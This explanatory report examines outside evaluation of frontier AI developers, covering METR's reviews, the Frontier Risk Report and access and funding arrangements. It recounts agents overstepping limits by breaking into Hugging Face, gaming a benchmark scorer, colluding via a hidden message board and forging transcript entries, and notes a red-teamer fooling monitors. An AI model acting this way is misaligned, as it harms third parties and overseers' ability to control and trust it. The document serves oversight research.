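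METR was more confident that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On the simplest reading, if the pace went from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase. An outside test of the finished models could not have separated these causes, because better tools and more hardware can lead to the same score.

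Readers cannot check this reasoning as they could in March. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers", which is a serious reason because rivals would naturally be interested in evidence about what speeds up AI research. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and it was free to share its main conclusions about risk. Still, the public has to take more on trust in this review, METR's most thorough, than in its others.

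### Four companies at once

METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report covered the same kind of danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR wanted to know how likely a rogue deployment was, in which agents run inside a company but outside its control. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR asked what harm the agents could do (means), why they might try (motive), and whether the company's safeguards would allow it (opportunity).

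The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and review unpublished evidence about how the companies controlled their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the joint report. METR said that, apart from redactions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

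According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment. The report is a machine-generated summary, so its figures deserve some caution. It lists 44 incidents of misalignment and reports that 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. The Decoder likewise reports that METR documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. A developer with thorough logs will report more incidents than one that rarely checks, so the company with the most reported incidents may be the safest.

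URIBurner also reports that monitors caught over 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios. If each harmful action had an independent 20% chance of getting through, a plan that needed three of them would succeed less than 1% of the time (0.2³). But if all three fall in the same blind spot, the monitor will miss them all, so it is worth having someone look for blind spots.

A METR staff member spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. METR (2026) reports that this person disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore concluded that disabling the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time, which did much of their planning in text that a monitor could read. This is reassuring only while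 models need to write down their plans, and later evidence from the AI Security Institute suggests that this need is shrinking.

The pilot required the companies' consent, so it gives the public no information about developers that did not take part. It also covers only one month.

### What 1,200 agents did at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to communicate, and together they broke into Hugging Face.

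OpenAI invited two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate. They worked at the company for six days over three visits, and spoke to nine of its researchers. As METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes, they had two main sources:

- more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to an unsanctioned message board
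- about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and its unedited reasoning.

About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Some specialised in coordinating the others and handed out hundreds of assignments, while others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. METR believes the group achieved things that even a long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone, so testing one copy at a time would have missed them.

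METR also concluded from the records that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The Decoder, relying on OpenAI's first report, had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because an estimated 30–40% of the target programs in ExploitGym can't be exploited through the intended flaw. (CVE-Bench avoids this problem by keeping a working attack for every task.) These agents looked for another way to pass. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, published under the same title, within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task.

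The agents didn't rely on the original cheat, because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. They spent days looking for a way around this check, and broke into Hugging Face to try to learn more about it. OpenAI had never turned on such a check, so the original cheat would have earned full marks, and the attack was pointless even for an agent trying only to maximize its score.

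Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. A score on ExploitGym would not have shown how many agents would join, that they recognised the attack as wrong, or why they took part.

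### How far to trust the investigation

Agents had planted false entries in around 7% of the transcripts used as evidence, while trying out ways to mislead the automatic scorer. All the false entries METR found were small, obvious tests, and none were aimed at people. METR looked for subtler tampering and found none, but a good enough forgery would have escaped detection.

The choice of records also limited what METR could conclude. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These could help reconstruct the attack, but they couldn't show what share of the agents took part, because they left out most of those that didn't. METR pointed out the limitation, and OpenAI later provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the board. METR revised its report substantially after each return visit.

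To check what its transcripts were still missing, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, because even if METR had traced all 100 messages, the 95% upper bound on the missing share would be about 3%, by the same rule that applies to clean test runs.

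A bigger weakness is that METR's staff could not read most of the evidence themselves. Many of the 1,300 transcripts run to millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 100 hours to read a transcript of 2 million tokens (about 1.5 million words), and 65 years of full-time work to read 1,300 of that length. METR therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which used about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided free.

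Those agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR caught them making errors, such as overlooking a large amount of data for a chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR did not notice any outright lies, but was not confident that it would have noticed them. Using another developer's model for part of the work would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might not have wanted a competitor's model to read its transcripts.

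METR also admits to a source of bias. Its work depends on good relations with developers, and it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns affected some of its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its claims about the questions it was asked. The admission is to METR's credit, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

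OpenAI set the boundaries of the investigation. It agreed to seven questions about the models, their instructions, their actions and their reasoning, and limited the dates to 26 June to 13 July. METR did not examine:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or how it arose in training
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how far the security breach extended and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
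- the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July
- whether OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

METR also could not run experiments on the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. The investigation therefore provides strong evidence of what happened but much weaker evidence of why a model would come to behave this way, and understanding the cause matters more for preventing a repeat. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent researchers to investigate the causes of serious incidents, or at least to review the developer's investigation.

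### The other incidents that summer

OpenAI had been running its own test, whereas an outside partner had built the tests in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. Claude's instructions in those tests described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected, and models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The AI Security Institute ran the test in which Claude Mythos 5 targeted real people, and disclosed the incident on 4 August. Internet access was deliberate in that test, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. The model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. The models in all these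 tests ran without their usual safeguards against hacking.

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and reported three incidents. It found a fourth in August only because it was collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, and came across a set that the first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found nothing else as serious. Its confidence in this result rests partly on one of its own models judging the behaviour of others, much as METR's did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

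The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR had cited the lack of major incidents in public use as a point in that model's favour. This was accurate, since the January incident happened during a test. But Anthropic's files already contained a record of the model breaking into a real system, and neither Anthropic nor METR knew about it.

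### Testing before and during internal use

METR argued in January 2025 that testing a model before public release is not enough, because a model can be dangerous before it is released. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack is the clearest example so far. OpenAI did not intend to release it, so a pre-release test would never have taken place.

Running the same test earlier would not solve the problem, because the Hugging Face attack happened during a capability test. Even the first evaluation of a new model involves using it, often with the safeguards off, so the isolation and monitoring have to work before the model runs. Outsiders can check both without the new model. METR's exercise at Anthropic, in which a person took the model's place, is a good example.

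Developers save far more versions of a model during training than outside specialists could test. It would make more sense to require an outside check when a company gives a model new powers, such as permission to change code without review or to direct large numbers of other agents. That rule would not have triggered a check in the January incident, because nobody meant to give Claude internet access, so someone also has to read the logs.

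Reviews also have to be quick. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models 113 days after the date it was assessing. If time horizons kept doubling every 131 days, as they have recently, the leading models' horizons would have grown by about 80% in that time. The pilot Frontier Risk Report appeared on 19 May and covered OpenAI up to mid-March. OpenAI has since said that its agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May, after the period the report covered.

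## Payment, access and the right to publish

OpenAI let METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning on condition that OpenAI could approve the report. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.5, charges for evaluations and also sells safety software. Such arrangements affect what an evaluator can find out, what it can tell the public, and how much it loses by displeasing a developer. The table compares the publicly known terms for the main organisations in these cases.

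| Organisation | Who pays | What access it gets | Who can review or block publication | What else it sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, plus a small Commission contract; developers give it free tokens | Unreleased models, their raw reasoning and some internal records | OpenAI, for GPT-5.6 Sol; Anthropic, for reviews of its risk reports; no company for the Frontier Risk Report, except for its own confidential information | Nothing to AI developers |
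| Apollo Research | Clients, at market rates; investors and donors support other work | GPT-5.5 and its written reasoning | OpenAI, under its usual terms | Software that monitors AI agents |
| EquiStamp | Evaluators and public bodies; one investment fund | Whatever its client passes on | Not public, but probably the client | Data annotation, adversarial testing, administration for research groups |
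| The Commission's contractors | The European Commission | Whatever the Commission obtains, possibly including a model's weights | The Commission | Varies by firm |

### Donations or fees

METR relies on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It still raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.

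METR does accept free tokens, but it probably depends on developers more for access to unreleased models, which it can't buy. The credits that OpenAI supplied for the Hugging Face investigation were worth about $400,000, or 0.6% of those commitments, so METR could have paid for them itself. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access to unreleased models voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". Refusing a developer's money removes one reason to go easy on it, but the evaluator still depends on the developer for access.

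Apollo Research thinks that evaluators should charge for their work, and it sets out its rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It generally asks clients for a fair market price and refuses any work for which the pay depends on the result. It takes no separate grants or investments from organisations that it tests or expects to test. Staff with a financial interest in a developer take no part in evaluating it. OpenAI has a compatible policy of offering to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, whatever they find, though some decline payment.

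The best argument for fees is that testing has to grow with the industry, and donors may not want to subsidise a service for some of the world's richest companies. Donors who want to prevent an AI catastrophe might also be more impressed by an alarming report than a dull one, although METR has published some fairly dull conclusions, including its view that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. Fees still create a more direct conflict of interest, because the company being tested pays the evaluator.

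In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, like EquiStamp. Apollo Research (2026) explained that it expected more demand for its work than a nonprofit could meet. It raised money from investors led by the venture capital firm 50Y and set up a separate team to build products, starting with software that monitors AI coding agents.

These products could bias Apollo's evaluations in either direction. Apollo is looking for its first customers among the leading developers and users of agents. Some may be developers whose models it tests, which gives it a reason not to offend them. But a finding that agents scheme against their users makes monitoring software easier to sell. The conflict would be worst if a developer bought Apollo's monitor and then hired Apollo to judge how well the developer supervises its agents.

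Apollo's published rules on conflicts of interest predate the change by two months and do not mention product sales. The rule about excluding staff may also work less well now, because any employee with Apollo shares stands to gain when a developer becomes a customer, and Apollo can hardly exclude all of them.

Apollo has tried to protect its mission by reserving board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI employee. Mission directors have one of the three seats, and would have two if the board grew to six, so the other directors can outvote them.

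### When a contractor wants the next job

A ban on pay that depends on the result covers only the current contract, so a contractor can still lose future work by reporting a fault, even if the client makes no threat. Suppose a contractor makes a profit of $10,000 on each project and has an 80% chance each time of getting another from the same client. It can expect four more projects (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …), worth $40,000 in profit. If reporting an embarrassing fault lowers its chance of getting the next project to 60%, and later chances stay at 80%, it can expect only three (0.6 × (1 + 4)). Reporting the fault therefore costs the contractor $10,000, as much as its entire profit on the current project.

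This is less worrying for EquiStamp than for a firm that works mainly for developers. METR wants accurate human completion times, and a contractor that supplies bad ones ought to lose its next job. The problem is errors the client would never notice. Suppose EquiStamp's engineers discovered after a test that their scoring script had passed some failed attempts. Telling the client might mean an unpaid rerun and a public correction, which would be especially hard on a firm with as little cash as EquiStamp had in 2025.

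Clients can make it less expensive for a contractor to report its own mistakes by agreeing in advance to pay for the reruns. They can also have a second firm check a random sample of the work. If five of 100 tasks are faulty, a sample of ten has a 42% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 30 has an 84% chance.

Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring auditors to disclose financial ties and imposing a waiting period on people who move between auditing and industry, in either direction. They also recommend standard contract terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. For example, developers could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors, so that an auditor's chance of further work would not depend on pleasing the company.

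A common fund would suit contractors less well, because an evaluator needs to be free to drop a firm that does poor work. Disclosure would be easier to extend to contractors. An evaluator could name the contractor in its report and state how much of the contractor's income comes from that evaluator and how much from AI developers.

### Who can stop a report

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under what it calls a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the public summary. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and would not judge conclusions about safety or risk. METR says the review did not lead it to change its conclusions or tone. METR is free to publish any part that depends only on information that is now public.

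OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. An informal understanding might not hold if a finding threatened a major launch. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors that show how far an evaluator's right to publish can extend. They define an unreleased model's output, and anything an evaluator creates by using the model, as confidential. One excerpt lifts this restriction for published research if the results come from a publicly released version. It also ends confidentiality for other information after two years, except for trade secrets.

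If an evaluator working under these terms found something so alarming that OpenAI abandoned the model, the evaluator might have to keep quiet for two years or more unless OpenAI gave permission. This could easily happen, since OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The excerpts come from more than one agreement, so a particular evaluator's terms may differ. One excerpt makes the contract itself confidential, which makes it hard for evaluators to compare terms.

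OpenAI says that it reviews reports for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, which is broader than METR's informal understanding. Correcting a date is harmless, but whether a model "concealed" its behaviour or merely failed to mention it is partly a matter of judgement, and a developer will usually prefer the milder wording.

OpenAI seems to have made little use of its power to redact so far. After the GPT-5 evaluation, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of them affected the conclusions or tone. Outsiders can't check this, but METR has since published plenty of unflattering material about OpenAI's models.

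METR negotiated better terms for its Frontier Risk Report. The four companies could redact their own non-public information and leave the pilot without public notice, but they had no right to approve the report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. It admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out those claims is ordinary caution, but the lack of comparisons is a loss for customers and regulators, who would find them very useful.

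An evaluator's own rules can also limit what it says publicly. METR gives unreleased models codenames such as "playful-panda" and warns its staff that even denying they have access to a model can reveal something. Staff also have to avoid sweeping statements about what developers can or cannot do, except in official communications. These precautions probably help METR get access, but they also make its silence about a developer hard to interpret, because METR may have found a problem it cannot discuss or may never have tested that developer's model.

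The right to publish is less useful if the developer chooses the evidence. In a 2026 letter to OpenAI, U.S. Senator Richard Blumenthal cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the Hugging Face review and allowed data from only one week. METR describes a period of two and a half weeks, but the agents used their message board only in the last six days, which may be the week Blumenthal meant.

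### What each level of access can show

The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels to make it more concrete. Each combines access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

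| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, read its reasoning, and test earlier versions and versions with fewer safeguards | The system prompt, broad topics in the training data, and how the safeguards work | Whether it has obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses |
| AL2 | Also retrain it on their own examples and see the probability of each token | Also how the developer ran its own tests, and the settings of the released system | How capable it is after stronger elicitation, and how well its safeguards resist targeted attacks |
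| AL3 | Also inspect and change its internal activity | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | Whether it has abilities or harmful tendencies that ordinary tests miss, and whether the developer's reported results hold up |

AL1 and AL2 allow at least 20 working days, and AL3 allows more. Charnock and colleagues match the levels to the code's standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is their interpretation, and the Commission may not share it.

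Token probabilities show what deeper access adds. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 1% of the time. An evaluator with AL1 access who asks 300 times will get about three such answers, and usually between one and six. With AL2 access, a single query shows the 1%. If the true rate were one in 100,000, asking 300 times would almost certainly not produce the answer, but an evaluator with AL2 access could still see its probability. This works only for short answers, because a long plan can take so many forms that nobody could add up all their probabilities.

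Retraining helps detect sandbagging. If a model's score rises from 45% to 90% after training on a handful of examples, the model probably already had most of the knowledge, because so few examples could not have taught it much. Apollo's published results for GPT-5.5 rely on the model's answers and written reasoning, both of which a model can control if it recognises the test.

With AL3 access, evaluators could also look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. Researchers have tried such methods on models with public weights. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues believed that no outside evaluator had tried full access of this kind on a closed model.

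Deeper access to a model does not fix a faulty test. For example, the scoring program in the first version of CVE-Bench would have counted the same false break-ins as successes at any of these access levels.

### Days instead of weeks

The code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found no sign that any company had allowed more, and Apollo and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had 10 working days with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, which was longer than Apollo and AISI had but half the time in the code.

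In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers also often have to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how fast they can use it.

A cap on tokens per minute can lower a model's score. Suppose four evaluators equally share a limit of one million tokens a minute, so each can use 360 million a day. Running METR's 228 tasks six times each requires 1,368 attempts. At 10 million tokens per attempt, that would take 38 days. An evaluator with only five days could use about 1.3 million tokens per attempt. Because larger token budgets raise scores, the five-day test would probably make the model look less capable than it is.

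Developers have serious reasons for limiting access. An outsider who studies a model's filters may learn how to get around them, and this knowledge would help criminals if it leaked. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Evaluators who work with several developers may unintentionally carry trade secrets from one to another. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, and only after they have shown they can protect it.

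In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, the credentials that software uses to reach a model, and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

Speed is the other main reason. Four weeks of testing can delay a launch and occupy the staff who support the evaluators. If the developer keeps improving the model during testing, the results may describe a version it never releases.

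Charnock and colleagues think developers can handle most of these risks and could offer AL2 access today. Evaluators can work through the developer's own servers, so the weights never leave the company, or they can work on its premises, as METR did at OpenAI. Some developers have already allowed outsiders to retrain models or see token probabilities, which supports this view. Security concerns also do little to explain why several evaluators should share one slow connection. More likely, the developer is short of computing power or has decided to use it for something else.

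### Evaluation, audit and certification

Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or the organisations that run them. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's claims, activities, technology and records to provide assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard.

Certification is a formal declaration that a product or organisation meets a published standard. Accreditation is a recognised body's confirmation that an auditor or certifier is competent.

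In the invented example of the shop's faulty program, the model's 58% success rate is an evaluation result. An auditor might check whether the developer ran that test before release, reported the score correctly and added the safeguards its policy required. To certify the model, someone would first have to set a standard for what score is acceptable and under what conditions.

METR said in an early post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it was not an auditor and had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. It left open the possibility of doing so later, depending partly on what governments wanted, whether developers would give it the necessary access, and whether it could hire enough people without neglecting its research. Its recent reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to auditing, since METR checked some of the company's claims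 against private evidence, but Anthropic wrote the claims and chose most of the evidence.

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits, which are separate from the access levels above. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, at which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now.

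Several groups have proposed common standards for evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. STREAM, a proposed reporting standard, lists the details of a test that developers should publish so that readers can judge the result. According to its *Careers* page, METR contributed to both.

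Government institutes have also begun to agree on methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, offers guidance for third-party evaluators in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). AISI expects the document to make evaluations easier to compare. Like AEF-1 and STREAM, it is not legally binding.

Binding rules are starting to appear in American states. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, calls the Illinois requirement for independent audits the main difference between that state's law and similar ones in California and New York. California has since moved in the same direction, when its governor signed laws in September 2026 that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs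 legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A registry shows who offers audits, but it guarantees quality only if the state tests auditors before listing them.

No national accreditation scheme for frontier AI auditors seems to be operating in the United States yet. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have the Department of Commerce accredit them, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee since 23 July.

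Even if the bill passes, the audits may be narrower than they sound. According to a summary by BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, auditors would check every year whether large developers comply with safety frameworks they wrote themselves. A developer that promised evaluators nothing might therefore pass, while one that promised them four weeks with each model and gave them three would fail on that point.
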